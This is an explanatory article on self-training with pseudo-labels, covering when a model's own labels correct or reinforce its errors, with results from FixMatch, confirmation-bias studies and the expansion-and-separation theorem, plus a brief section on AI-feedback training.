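# When self-training on a model's own labels corrects errors and when it confirms them

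## What is self-training, and how could a model learn from its own labels?

Self-training is a machine learning technique in which a model learns from labels that a model, often the same one, has produced. It is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a small set of labelled examples with a large set of unlabelled ones. A labelled example is an input paired with its right answer, such as a photograph with the word "dog" attached, and an unlabelled example is the input alone. Labelling takes human time, whereas anyone can collect raw photographs or text from the web in bulk. But a model that learns from its own answers may also learn its own mistakes and become more confident in them, which researchers call confirmation bias. Self-training can either correct errors or confirm them, and theorists have worked out some of the conditions under which each happens. Language models that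 grade their own answers now raise the same question about value judgments, where it is often unclear what a right answer would be.

### The basic loop

Take a mail filter. A user marks 100 messages as spam or not spam and leaves another 10,000 unsorted. Self-training then runs like this:

1. Train a model, the teacher, on the 100 marked messages.
2. Let the teacher predict "spam" or "not spam" for the unsorted ones. Each prediction becomes a pseudo-label, a predicted label that training treats as if it were true.
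3. Train a second model, the student, on the marked and the pseudo-labelled messages together.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

The teacher and student can be the same network at two points in training. Pseudo-labels can be hard or soft. If the teacher gives a message a 0.8 probability of being spam, the hard pseudo-label is just "spam". The soft pseudo-label keeps both probabilities, 0.8 for spam and 0.2 for not spam, so the student is also trained on the teacher's uncertainty.

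Many versions accept only some of the predictions in each round. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the method, describe the usual rule, which is to take the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold is awkward. A low one admits many wrong labels, and a high one places a lot of trust in a confidence score that itself rests on a handful of true labels. The student then minimises a sum of three terms:

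(average loss on the true labels) + γ × (average loss on the pseudo-labels) + λ × (size of the model's parameters)

Here γ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. The last term, weighted by λ, is a regulariser, which favours some solutions over others even when they fit the labels equally well. Most of the explanation depends on this term.

Self-training dates back at least to Scudder (1965), whose *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* analysed a machine that used its own output in place of a teacher. Scudder derived that the machine never matches the optimal detector but in practice does almost as well. Yarowsky (1995) was part of a wave of applications to language that revived interest in unlabelled data, and Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied a very simple version of self-training to deep neural networks.

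Lee used hard pseudo-labels and recalculated them at every update of the network. The pseudo-labels had zero weight in the loss for the first 100 epochs, and their weight then rose steadily until epoch 600, since weighting them heavily too early disturbs learning even from the true labels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 true labels had a test error of 21.89%, and adding pseudo-labels for the rest of the data reduced it to 16.15%. With 600 true labels the error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%, and with 3,000 it fell from 3.72% to 2.80%. Results with 100 labels depended heavily on which digits were labeled, so Lee repeated that experiment 30 times and reported an uncertainty of 1 to 1.5 percentage points, well below the gain.

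### Why copying the teacher achieves nothing

These gains should seem odd. Nobody has read the other 10,000 messages, and the mail filter computes its pseudo-labels from only the user's 100 marks and the messages themselves, so the new labels contain no information that the teacher didn't already have. If the teacher mistakes newsletters for spam, it will label the unsorted newsletters as spam too, and the student will train on that error thousands of times.

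For the simplest kind of learner, which just picks the rule with the fewest training errors, Chapelle (2006) notes in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* that the unlabelled data have "no effect on the solution at all". The teacher already makes the fewest possible errors on the true labels, and it makes none on the pseudo-labels because it produced them. No other rule can make fewer errors in total, and any rule that ties must agree with the teacher on every unlabelled example.

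Neural networks are trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is smoother than a count of errors and falls as the network assigns more probability to the given label. In a blog post, the Stanford AI Lab explains that if nothing else constrains the student, it can push this loss to zero by scaling up the teacher's scores without limit. Every probability of 0.6 then moves towards 1, but the boundary between the classes stays where it was, so the student becomes more confident while its error rate stays the same. Soft pseudo-labels avoid this inflated confidence, but the student still learns to copy the teacher, because the loss is lowest when it reproduces the teacher's probabilities.

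Lee's network improved after pseudo-labelling every unlabelled digit, so Amini and colleagues overstate the point when they write that pseudo-labelling all the data in the first round gives a classifier that performs identically to the first one. The difference comes from how Lee trained the network. He used dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step, so many thinned versions of the network had to fit the same label. He also shows that training on these pseudo-labels amounts to penalizing indecision, which pushes the boundary between classes away from places where many inputs lie. In his experiment, a measure of the network's indecision on the unlabelled digits fell from 0.0349 to 0.0067.

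So the extra information has to come from how the inputs are distributed and clustered, and the student needs an inductive bias that uses this structure.

### Groups and neighbours

Suppose each message is a dot on a sheet of paper, with similar messages close together. Spam forms one cloud between 0 and 4 centimetres from the left edge, and legitimate mail forms another between 6 and 10, with no dots between them. Only two dots have true labels, a spam message at 0.5 and a legitimate one at 6.5. A teacher model trained on only these two puts its boundary halfway between them, at 3.5, so it gives every spam message between 3.5 and 4 the pseudo-label "not spam".

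Now the student gets all the dots and a preference for boundaries with empty space around them. A line at 5 contradicts the few pseudo-labels at the edge of the cloud, which adds a small penalty, but it has empty space on both sides. If the preference is strong enough, the line moves to 5, which puts the misfiled spam on the correct side. This correction used no new labels, only the position of the gap, which the two labelled dots alone could not have revealed.

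The picture works because it satisfies the cluster assumption, which says that cases in the same dense group of data tend to share a label. Chapelle gives an equivalent form, that the boundary between classes should run through a sparse region, and illustrates it with handwritten digits. A shape halfway between a 0 and a 1 would be a very elongated zero, which people rarely write. The assumption does not require each class to be a single group. Spam may form one group of fake invoices and another of miracle cures, as long as neither group contains much legitimate mail.

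When the inputs are photographs or sentences, recent work defines "close together" in terms of small alterations. Two inputs are neighbours if a small change that preserves the meaning can connect them, as with two crops of one photograph, or two copies of an advert with different names in the greeting. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise definition. Each input has a set containing its permitted alterations and everything within a small distance of them, and two inputs are neighbours when their sets overlap. A model has input consistency if it gives the same answer to an input and to its altered versions. The regulariser penalises the student for every input whose answer some permitted alteration would change.

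This penalty acts along chains of neighbours. One advert neighbours another, which neighbours a third, and after enough steps the first and last may have hardly a word in common. A fully consistent student must give the same answer along the whole chain, so the penalty pushes a wrong pseudo-label in the middle towards the labels on both sides. The Stanford AI Lab uses dogs and cats to show how this can fail. Consistency does nothing to align the labels of two kinds of dog if no chain joins them, and it forces one label on both dogs and cats if a chain connects them. Wei and colleagues address these failures with two formal conditions, expansion (the examples in each class are well connected) and separation (neighbours rarely belong to different classes). They prove that under these conditions the student ends up more accurate than a reasonably good teacher.

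### What unlabelled data cannot do alone

All of this assumes some link between the arrangement of the inputs and their labels. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál showed that without such a link, unlabelled data helps very little for some basic tasks. They gave the learner complete knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, as if it had infinite unlabelled data. Then they counted how many labelled examples it needs when the true labels are the ones that make the task hardest.

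Their simplest task has one number per input, with label 1 up to some unknown cut-off and label 0 beyond it. The cut-off must lie between the highest example labelled 1 and the lowest labelled 0. A learner without unlabelled data can place its cut-off at the highest 1, and then needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labelled examples to get an error below ε with probability 1 − δ. A learner that knows the distribution can instead choose the point that splits the probability between those two examples in half, and then needs about ln(1/δ)/2ε plus a small correction. For an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, that is roughly 185 examples instead of 300. As the required confidence rises, the ratio between the two figures approaches two, and they prove that no method can raise it much above that.

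The reason is that the number line can be stretched like a rubber band until the inputs lie evenly along it, and a cut-off is still a cut-off after stretching. The clumps and gaps in the original data therefore give no clue to where the cut-off is. The proof covers cut-offs and unions of intervals on a line, with smooth input distributions, and allows noisy labels. The broader conjecture is that every class of rules has its own constant, which caps the advantage from unlabeled data.

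Five years later Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, largely confirmed the conjecture for finite classes of rules, but also showed that the cap on the advantage grows with the class. For a finite class the cap is on the order of the logarithm of the number of rules. For others it scales with the VC-dimension (the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way), and when that dimension is infinite the advantage can be unlimited. Unlabelled data can reveal that two rules almost never disagree on real inputs, so the learner doesn't need labels to tell them apart. Large neural networks have enormous VC-dimensions, so a cap of this kind still allows a large advantage for them.

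Unlabelled data can help more under certain assumptions, though the benefit depends on their details. Singh (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, identified large classes of problems where semi-supervised learning clearly outperforms supervised learning. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, summarise one part of that work as showing that unlabelled data help when the gap between groups is wide enough for the unlabelled points to reveal it but too narrow for the labelled points to do so. The mail example is such a case. Göpfert and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were often unfair, for instance because they gave one side the exact distribution of inputs. But they also construct fair cases in which unlabelled data make the error shrink exponentially with the number of labels, rather than in proportion to the inverse of its square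 root.

Ben-David and colleagues give counterexamples to the cluster assumption. In one, two classes follow bell curves of equal width centred at 0 and 2. The curves overlap so much that their sum has a single peak, at 1, which is also where the best boundary lies. A student model that moves its boundary toward sparser regions therefore moves away from the correct answer. In another, the centres are 0 and 4 and the widths are unequal. The sum has a dip between the groups, but a boundary there errs about 21% of the time, against 17% for the best one. In both cases each group has a single label, as the assumption seems to require. Ben-David and colleagues add that the common assumptions come with no reliable way of checking whether they hold for a given problem, which is probably the most serious objection to relying on them.

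### AI feedback

Developers of language models now use a related loop to shape behaviour. In training on AI feedback, a model writes two answers to the same request. A language model, called the feedback model, compares them against a written principle, such as "choose the less harmful answer", and picks one. Developers collect many such picks as the training signal. Commonly they first train a separate model to predict the picks, then adjust the original model until its answers score well. People write the principle, but no person judges the individual pair, so each pick works as a pseudo-label, hard if it is a bare choice and soft if the feedback model gives a probability. When the feedback model is the model in training, or a close relative of it, teacher and student share most of their knowledge and probably many of their blind spots. As with the mail filter, it is then unclear what the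 student can learn from the labels. One possible source is the written principle, which adds human input that ordinary pseudo-labels lack. Comparing two finished answers may also be easier than writing a good one, in which case the picks could draw on knowledge that the model fails to use when it writes. But if the feedback model misapplies the principle in the same way each time, the training signal will repeat that error thousands of times, as the mail filter did with the newsletters.

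## How does self-training confirm a model's own mistakes?

Suppose the mail filter gives a legitimate newsletter a 0.6 probability of being spam. Self-training adds the newsletter to the training set with the label "spam". Greater certainty lowers the loss, so further training might raise the probability to 0.7 and eventually to 0.96. The newsletter then passes almost any confidence threshold and enters the next round as one of the filter's highest-confidence examples. The same weights score every other newsletter, so their spam probabilities tend to rise too. The only check on these labels comes from the 100 messages that the user marked, and perhaps none of those was a newsletter.

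### Where the push comes from

Call the predicted probability of spam p and the target q. With two classes, a network computes p from a score z by the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this loss with respect to z is p − q. Training moves z against the slope, so z rises when p is below q and does not change when they are equal.

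A soft pseudo-label that copies the current prediction has q = 0.6, so the slope p − q is 0 and z doesn't change. A hard pseudo-label has q = 1, so the slope is −0.4 and the update raises z. With a step size of 1, three updates with the hard label raise p from 0.6 to 0.69, 0.75 and then 0.80. The same would happen if the message really were spam, because p − q doesn't depend on the true label.

If the user had marked the newsletter as legitimate, q would be 0 and the slope +0.6, a stronger pull in the opposite direction. At p = 0.95 the difference is larger, with a slope of magnitude 0.95 for the true label and 0.05 for the pseudo-label. A confident mistake is therefore quite easy to fix when a true label bears on it, but most of the unlabelled data has no such label.

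Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) prove in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that a model may never change when it trains on its own soft labels, so they recommend hard ones. In one experiment they trained a network on nearly upright digits, then self-trained it on unlabelled digits at gradually steeper angles, up to 60 degrees. On the most rotated digits, the network reached 83.8% accuracy with hard labels and 44.1% with soft ones. It still classified most digits correctly after each small increase in angle, so training on hard labels mostly reinforced correct predictions.

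Soft labels don't reliably prevent this either, because in practice they rarely equal the current prediction exactly. Many methods also add a loss term that penalises uncertain predictions. In the newsletter example, such a term with a weight of 0.4 gives a slope of about −0.04, which is a tenth of the slope from the hard label and in the same direction.

### An early demonstration

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) used that weight in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, the best-known demonstration of the problem. Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and ships, with true labels for only 500 or 4,000 of the training images. They trained a 13-layer network on the images with true labels for ten epochs, then on all the training images for about 400 more. After each epoch, the network's latest probabilities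 became the new soft pseudo-labels.

They compared this naive version with two remedies. Mixup trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70% dog and 30% ship gets a label of 0.7 dog and 0.3 ship. The network then sees fewer targets close to 1, which lowers its confidence. The other remedy puts at least 16 true labels in every batch of 100 images. With only 500 true labels in total, a batch would otherwise contain about one, and the pseudo-labels would dominate the loss.

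| Validation error on CIFAR-10 | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| With 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| With both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

Arazo and colleagues also trained the network on the true labels alone, which gave a test error of 43.64% with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. The comparison is rough because these runs used image distortions that the naive version of self-training lacked. Still, it suggests that naive self-training lowered the error when it started from 4,000 labels and raised it when it started from 500.

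The paper also measured how certain the network was about the images it got wrong. This certainty rose steeply during training under naive pseudo-labelling, but mixup kept it down. With 500 labels, requiring at least 16 labelled images per mini-batch lowered it slightly further.

The remedies have limits. With 500 labels, raising the minimum to 64 true labels per batch increased the error to 19.40%, probably because the network then saw too little of the unlabelled data. On a different network, a Wide ResNet, mixup and a minimum of 16 true labels per batch still left an error of 29.50%. The network had fitted wrong pseudo-labels and had not learned the true labels properly. Adding dropout and more varied image distortions reduced the error to 10.94%.

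The stage of training also matters. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, the network corrected very few of its wrong pseudo-labels. Mixing in better labels from a clustering method for five epochs helped most at the very start of training, before the network had fitted many mistakes.

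### Why a threshold needs honest confidence

The usual defence is a confidence threshold. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) is an influential example. For each unlabelled image, the network classifies a lightly altered copy, flipped or shifted by a few pixels. If the top class has a probability of at least 0.95, it becomes a hard pseudo-label, and the network trains to predict it from a heavily distorted copy of the same image. Otherwise the image adds nothing to the loss. FixMatch reached 88.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 40 true labels.

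The distortion matters here as much as the threshold, because it prevents the network from satisfying the loss by repeating its answer to the same input. When Sohn and colleagues removed the light alteration from the labelling step, the network overfitted its own guesses. A threshold of 0.95 gave the lowest error, 0.97 and 0.99 were hardly worse, and a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. Higher thresholds left fewer pseudo-labels but more accurate ones. However, *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) notes that a very conservative threshold may select mostly easy examples, which add little new information.

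Filtering a model's labels by confidence assumes that confidence tracks correctness. If it did so perfectly, 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.95 or more would contain at most about 50 mistakes. But if a spam classifier is confident that newsletters are spam, the threshold keeps those wrong labels and discards correct predictions made with less confidence. Self-training also weakens the link between confidence and correctness, because training on hard labels raises the probability of right and wrong answers alike. After enough rounds, a score of 0.96 may only reflect repeated training on the same label.

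Sohn and colleagues found that accuracy can depend heavily on which labelled examples the network starts with. In an extreme test, they gave it just one labelled image per class and left every other setting unchanged, including the threshold of 0.95. Median accuracy was 78% when the examples were highly typical, such as a clear side view of a ship. When the examples were outliers, it was 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

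### Errors from the data and errors from training

*Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) splits the error into two parts. Data bias is the error the teacher has before any self-training, caused by which images happened to be labeled and which network it started from. Training bias is the error that self-training adds. The paper measures both by the share of wrong pseudo-labels in each class.

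One study used CIFAR-100 with four labelled images for each of its 100 classes. Choosing a different four images, or starting from a network with different earlier training, could completely change the accuracy on a class such as cattle, an effect called data bias. After training with FixMatch, accuracy rose from about 60% to 80% on some classes but fell from 15% to zero on others.

With a network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, FixMatch raised overall accuracy from 48.2% to 53.1%, but this average hid its failure on the 20 worst classes, where accuracy averaged 1.0%. On average, the method accepted pseudo-labels for more than 70% of the unlabelled images, and the accuracy of those labels kept falling until it was below 60%.

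To reduce training bias, Chen and colleagues gave the network two output modules on top of shared lower layers. One produces the pseudo-labels and learns only from true labels. The other learns from the pseudo-labels and is discarded after training. Wrong pseudo-labels can still distort the shared layers, but they no longer train the module that produces them. With this change, overall accuracy rose to 60.6%, and accuracy on the 20 worst-performing classes averaged 28.5%.

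Data bias is harder to reduce, since nobody has the true labels that would reveal it. Chen and colleagues approximated it by searching for the worst plausible classifier, one that gets every labelled image right and contradicts as many current pseudo-labels as possible. They then adjusted the shared layers until even this classifier contradicted few pseudo-labels, which moves unlabelled images away from the class boundaries. Accuracy rose to 70.4% overall, but only to 34.5% on the 20 worst classes. Because the search measures mistakes against the current pseudo-labels, the method would probably not correct a group of images that are all mislabelled in the same way and lie far from any boundary.

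### Groups that gain and groups that lose

Zhu, Luo and Liu made this unevenness their subject. In *The Rich Get Richer* (2021) they measure it with a benefit ratio for each group:

(accuracy with self-training − accuracy from the few true labels) / (accuracy if every example had a true label − accuracy from the few true labels)

A ratio of 1 means that self-training did as well as full labelling, and a negative ratio means that it made the group worse off.

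In their theory, more training examples reduce the error that comes from a small sample, but pseudo-labels add the teacher's mistakes. For example, if a group has 400 true labels and 9,600 pseudo-labels, the 95% confidence bound on its sampling error falls by 0.118, from 0.148 to 0.030. If 5% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, they add 0.048 to the error, and the predicted benefit ratio is about 0.6. If 14% are wrong, they add 0.134, which is more than the reduction in sampling error, and the ratio is about −0.1.

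This calculation compares upper limits on the error, so it indicates which groups are at risk but cannot show that any of them will do worse. It also assumes that the student reproduces every wrong pseudo-label, although Wei and colleagues prove that neighbouring examples can correct such errors.

The experiments mostly fit the prediction. Across several methods and several image and text datasets, classes that started with higher accuracy improved more, even when all classes were the same size. The weakest classes often barely improved, and on CIFAR-100 some became less accurate.

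The most troubling results come from Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic and by the identities they mention. With 400 true labels, the benefit ratio was 29% for non-toxic comments mentioning white people, but −8% for those mentioning Black people and −14% for those mentioning Latino people. Because there are only two labels, lower accuracy on non-toxic comments means the classifier wrongly flagged more of them as toxic.

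Zhu and colleagues then balanced the group sizes in both the labelled and unlabelled data, which left one negative ratio out of eight. It was for non-toxic comments mentioning white people, the group that had previously benefited most, so these figures are probably quite noisy. When they used 800 true labels as well as balancing, all eight ratios were positive, between 4% and 25%.

The problem is worse for rare classes. They tend to have few true labels, so the model's early predictions for them are weak and seldom pass the threshold. Most accepted pseudo-labels then belong to common classes, and the student learns to predict the common classes even more often. A model can also stop predicting classes that aren't rare. When Chen and colleagues tested FixMatch on images spread evenly over 100 classes, it had stopped predicting at least one class after 5,000 iterations.

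One response is FlexMatch, which lowers the threshold for classes the network has learned poorly. With four labels per class and no earlier training, Chen and colleagues found that it reached 59.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 50.6% for FixMatch. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 89.6% compared with 96.5% for FixMatch, presumably because a lower threshold also lets in more wrong labels.

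### What newer work leaves open

Self-training still filters pseudo-labels mainly by confidence, though researchers lack a general justification for doing so. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) describes the theoretical case as heuristic. It gives an exact formula for the bias that a threshold causes, but only in a regression later run on the pseudo-labelled data. *CoVar* (2026) points out that thresholds ignore how the remaining probability is spread. A prediction of 0.95 for "dog" is treated the same whether the other 0.05 is all on "wolf" or scattered over many classes, so the method adds a measure of that spread.

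Neither helps much when the unlabelled data contain things outside the labelled classes, a case *C-Score* (2026) examines. If the only classes are cats and dogs, a photograph of a bicycle will get a wrong label however confident the network is.

*DualFete* (2025), a study of medical images, concludes that remedies such as mixup and a minimum share of true labels reduce confirmation bias only to some extent. Correcting the labels directly may not help either. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), a learned correction alone failed to improve a method with adaptive thresholds and sometimes made it worse. The correction worked best when combined with a score for choosing which examples to use.

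A more principled approach corrects the loss itself. It uses the labelled examples to estimate how much the pseudo-labels distort the loss, then subtracts that estimate. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) builds on this idea because wrong pseudo-labels can otherwise outweigh the trusted labels of a minority group. According to the paper, the guarantees of earlier versions hold only at an ideal end point that training never quite reaches, and those versions set the weight of the pseudo-labels in advance, as if their quality were already known. The correction also needs true labels from the group that the model gets wrong, so if the user never marked a newsletter, the method can't estimate the distortion for newsletters.

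## When do correct neighbours overrule a wrong label?

Even if the mail filter's user never marked a newsletter, the correctly labelled newsletters can outweigh a few that the teacher mislabels, as long as the student has to treat similar messages alike. A theorem by Wei and colleagues gives the conditions for this and bounds the student's remaining error.

### Ten newsletters in a ring

Suppose ten legitimate newsletters, numbered in order, form a ring in which each is a neighbour of the two beside it. The teacher labels numbers 4 and 5 as spam and the other eight correctly.

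A student trained under a strict rule that neighbours must get the same answer has two options, because newsletter 1 must match 2, 2 must match 3, and so on round the ring. It can call all ten legitimate, which contradicts two pseudo-labels, or call all ten spam, which contradicts eight. If it also tries to fit the pseudo-labels, it will call them all legitimate, which corrects both mistakes without any true labels.

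If we cut the links between 3 and 4 and between 5 and 6, numbers 4 and 5 are still neighbours of each other but have no links to the other eight. The student can then label the eight legitimate and the two spam, which gives all neighbours the same label and matches every pseudo-label. The correct labels would contradict two pseudo-labels, so the student keeps both mistakes, and more rounds of the same training won't remove them.

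In practice the rule is a penalty, so the student can break it. Take a ring of 100 newsletters, ten of them mislabelled. With the theorem's weights, the penalty is 1.4 points for each pseudo-label the student contradicts and 2.4 points for each newsletter whose answer changes under some permitted alteration. If the ten mistakes are spread out, so that each has a correctly labelled newsletter on both sides, the penalty is 14 points for correcting them and 24 for keeping them, so the student corrects them. If they sit in a row, the penalty for correcting them is still 14 points, but the penalty for keeping them is only 4.8, because the answers clash only at the two ends of the row. The student then keeps all ten mistakes, although 90% of the pseudo-labels were right.

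A wrong label is a scattered error if most of its neighbours have correct labels. It is a systematic error if it belongs to a connected group of cases that are all mislabelled in the same way. Systematic errors can survive on the long ring because a row of wrong labels has only two outside neighbours, however long it is.

### Expansion and separation

Wei and colleagues rule out such layouts with two conditions on the data. Both use neighbours, again meaning inputs whose sets of permitted alterations overlap. The neighbourhood of a group V, written N(V), contains all the neighbours of its members, including the members themselves.

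Expansion requires small groups to have much larger neighbourhoods. A class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every group V that makes up at most a share a of the class obeys

P(N(V)) ≥ min{c × P(V), 1}

where P is the share of that class. With a = 0.1 and c = 6, any group that makes up 1% of the legitimate mail must have a neighbourhood of at least 6% of it, and a group of 10% must have one of at least 60%. The condition covers every possible group, so a single close-knit group with few outside links is enough to violate it. In the ring of 100, the row of ten has a neighbourhood of twelve, a factor of only 1.2.

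Separation requires that neighbours almost never belong to different classes. The share of inputs whose true label would change under some permitted alteration must be below a failure rate μ. For example, a photograph of a dog beside a cat, with the true label "dog", counts towards this share if a permitted crop removes the dog.

Neither condition requires the classes to look like clusters, although the older cluster assumption suggests they should. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions, one cloud per class. Two points from the same cloud typically lie about 1.4 apart, but the centres of two clouds need to be only on the order of √(log d / d) apart, roughly 0.03 when d is 10,000. Grouping a sample of these points by distance would therefore not recover the classes. Yet if a point's permitted alterations are all the points within 1/(2√d) of it,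 every group of up to half a class expands by a factor of 1.5, and the classes are almost perfectly separated. Tripling that radius gives a factor of 6 for groups of up to 16% of a class.

### The theorem

The student in the theorem minimises

(c + 1)/(c − 1) × D + 2c/(c − 1) × R − E

Here D is the share of inputs on which the student contradicts the pseudo-label, R is the share on which some permitted alteration changes the student's answer, and E is the teacher's error rate. E is constant, so it doesn't affect which student scores best. With c = 6 the two weights are 1.4 and 2.4. Practical methods also train the student to match pseudo-labels and to keep its answer when an input is altered, and *FixMatch* combines both aims in a single loss. According to *Towards Robust Pseudo-Label Learning in Semantic Segmentation* (2025), the leading methods for labelling every pixel of an image also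 combine them when training on unlabelled data.

For their theorem, Wei and colleagues also assume that the teacher's error rate on its worst class, ā, is below 1/3, and that every group of up to a share ā of a class expands by a factor above 3. They define c as the smaller of that factor and 1/ā. The limit is 1/ā because a neighbourhood can't be larger than the class. If the teacher mislabels a quarter of the legitimate mail, those mistakes can expand fourfold at most.

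Under these assumptions, the student that minimises the objective satisfies

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Suppose the teacher mislabels 10% of every class, c is 6 and μ is 0.5%. The first term is 4% and the second is 1.2%, so the student's error is at most 5.2%, about half the teacher's. If c were 3, the first term alone would equal the teacher's 10%. If c stays at 6 but μ rises to 5%, the bound is 4% + 12% = 16%, which is above the teacher's error. A student might still improve in both cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

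The bound is below the teacher's error only when μ is less than (c − 3)/(2c) times that error. With c = 6 this factor is a quarter, so μ must be below 2.5% for a teacher with a 10% error rate. However large c is, μ must be below half the teacher's error. This is demanding for an accurate teacher. At a 1% error rate and c = 6, μ must be below 0.25%, meaning that alterations change the true class of fewer than one input in 400.

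*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the result to weighted errors, where a mistake on one class can count more than a mistake on another. This matters for the rare classes that self-training tends to neglect. The extension again requires a factor above 3.

### The counting argument

The proof bounds how many pseudo-labels a student can contradict. It is easiest to follow when separation is perfect and the student is fully consistent. Suppose the teacher errs on 10% of every class, and let c be 6. A student that got everything right would be consistent everywhere and would contradict only the teacher's mistakes, which are 10% of the inputs. The student that minimises the objective can't contradict more than 10%, because the perfect student would then have a lower objective value.

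Let V be the inputs that both the teacher and the student get wrong. Suppose V made up 3% of the data.

1. By expansion, the neighbours of V within its own true classes make up at least 6 × 3% = 18% of the data.
2. The student gives neighbours the same answer, so it is wrong on all of that 18%.
3. The teacher is wrong on only 10% of the data, so it labelled at least 8% of the data, all of it within this neighbourhood, correctly. The student contradicts every one of those labels.
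4. The student also contradicts the teacher on the 7% of the data where it fixed a mistake.

That adds up to 15%, over the 10% limit, so V must be smaller than 3%. In general, if V has share v, the student contradicts at least (cv − E) + (E − v) = (c − 1)v of the pseudo-labels. This can't exceed E, so v is at most E/(c − 1), which is 2% here.

The student may also make new mistakes on inputs that the teacher got right. Let w be their share of all inputs. Each new mistake contradicts a pseudo-label, and so does each correction, so w + (E − v) can't exceed E, which means that w can't exceed v. Total error is therefore at most 2E/(c − 1), or 4%, with at most 2% inherited from the teacher and at most 2% new. Because of the factor of 2, c has to exceed 3 for this bound to be lower than the teacher's error.

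Real students are not perfectly consistent. For the general case, Wei and colleagues set the inconsistent inputs aside, repeat the count and prove that any student's error is at most its score on the objective. The bound then follows quickly. A perfectly correct classifier has D = E and R below μ, so its score is below

(c + 1)/(c − 1) × E + 2c/(c − 1) × μ − E = 2/(c − 1) × E + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

The best student scores no higher than this, and its error is no higher than its score.

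The same inequality explains why copying the teacher is no longer the easy solution under a consistency penalty. A copy scores 2c/(c − 1) × R − E, and since its error is E, this score must be at least E. R is therefore at least (c − 1)/c × E, or 8.3% of inputs in the example. Without the constant −E, the loss is at least 20 points per 100 inputs for a copy and at most 15.2 for the correct answers, with μ at 0.5%. When the data expand, a teacher's mistakes always have a long border with correctly labelled cases, and keeping those mistakes adds to the student's consistency penalty.

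A companion theorem needs no pseudo-labels. It assumes that every group of up to half a class expands by some factor c above 1 and that no true class is too small. A classifier that is as consistent as possible while using each class often enough then recovers the true classes with an error of at most μ times the larger of c/(c − 1) and 2. With c = 1.5 and μ = 0.5%, that is 1.5%. Such a classifier can separate spam from legitimate mail but can't identify which group is spam. So in principle the arrangement of the data can be enough to separate the classes with few errors, and labels are needed only to name them. The pseudo-label theorem requires a larger c because training on wrong pseudo-labels can introduce errors, but it requires expansion only for groups as small as the teacher's set of mistakes.

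### How strongly to alter the inputs

Stronger alterations make neighbourhoods larger, which raises c. They also make an altered input more likely to cross into another class, which raises μ. If the only permitted change to an email is a new name in the greeting, few messages are neighbours and hardly any alterations move a message into another class. If any rewording that keeps the general topic is permitted, a bank's real security warning and a fraudulent copy of it may become neighbours. The table uses made-up values to show how stronger alterations affect the bound for a teacher that mislabels 10% of every class.

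| Alterations | c | μ | From the teacher's mistakes | From failed separation | Bound on student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4 | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Moderate | 6 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| Strong | 9 | 4% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 11.5% |

The Stanford AI Lab suggests that this is why heavy distortion helps methods such as *FixMatch*, and warns that too much would violate separation. The theorem doesn't help anyone choose how much distortion to use, though, because c and μ depend on the true classes of unlabelled inputs. The weights in the objective also depend on c. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues chose the weight of the consistency penalty by checking accuracy on held-out data with true labels.

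### Evidence from generated images

Expansion is a property of the whole distribution of inputs, and you can almost never see it in a training set. Two training images are rarely so alike that a tiny change connects them, even if both show the same breed of dog in the same pose. If you drew links between the images that are that close, most images would have none.

Wei and colleagues got around this with BigGAN, a neural network that generates realistic images and can produce endless variations of each one. They treated its output as the whole distribution, grouped the images into ten broad categories such as dog, insect and truck, and trained a classifier on 1,000 images from each. The classifier mislabelled 6.26% of images.

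They then took 200 new images from each category and, for each one, searched the generator's output for a similar image that the classifier got wrong. For 20% of them, the search found one within a fixed distance, equivalent to an average change of 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairs looked nearly identical. The mislabelled images made up 6.26% of the distribution and their neighbourhood about 20%, so the expansion factor was roughly 3.2. The nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away, which fits the idea that expansion holds for the distribution but not for the sample.

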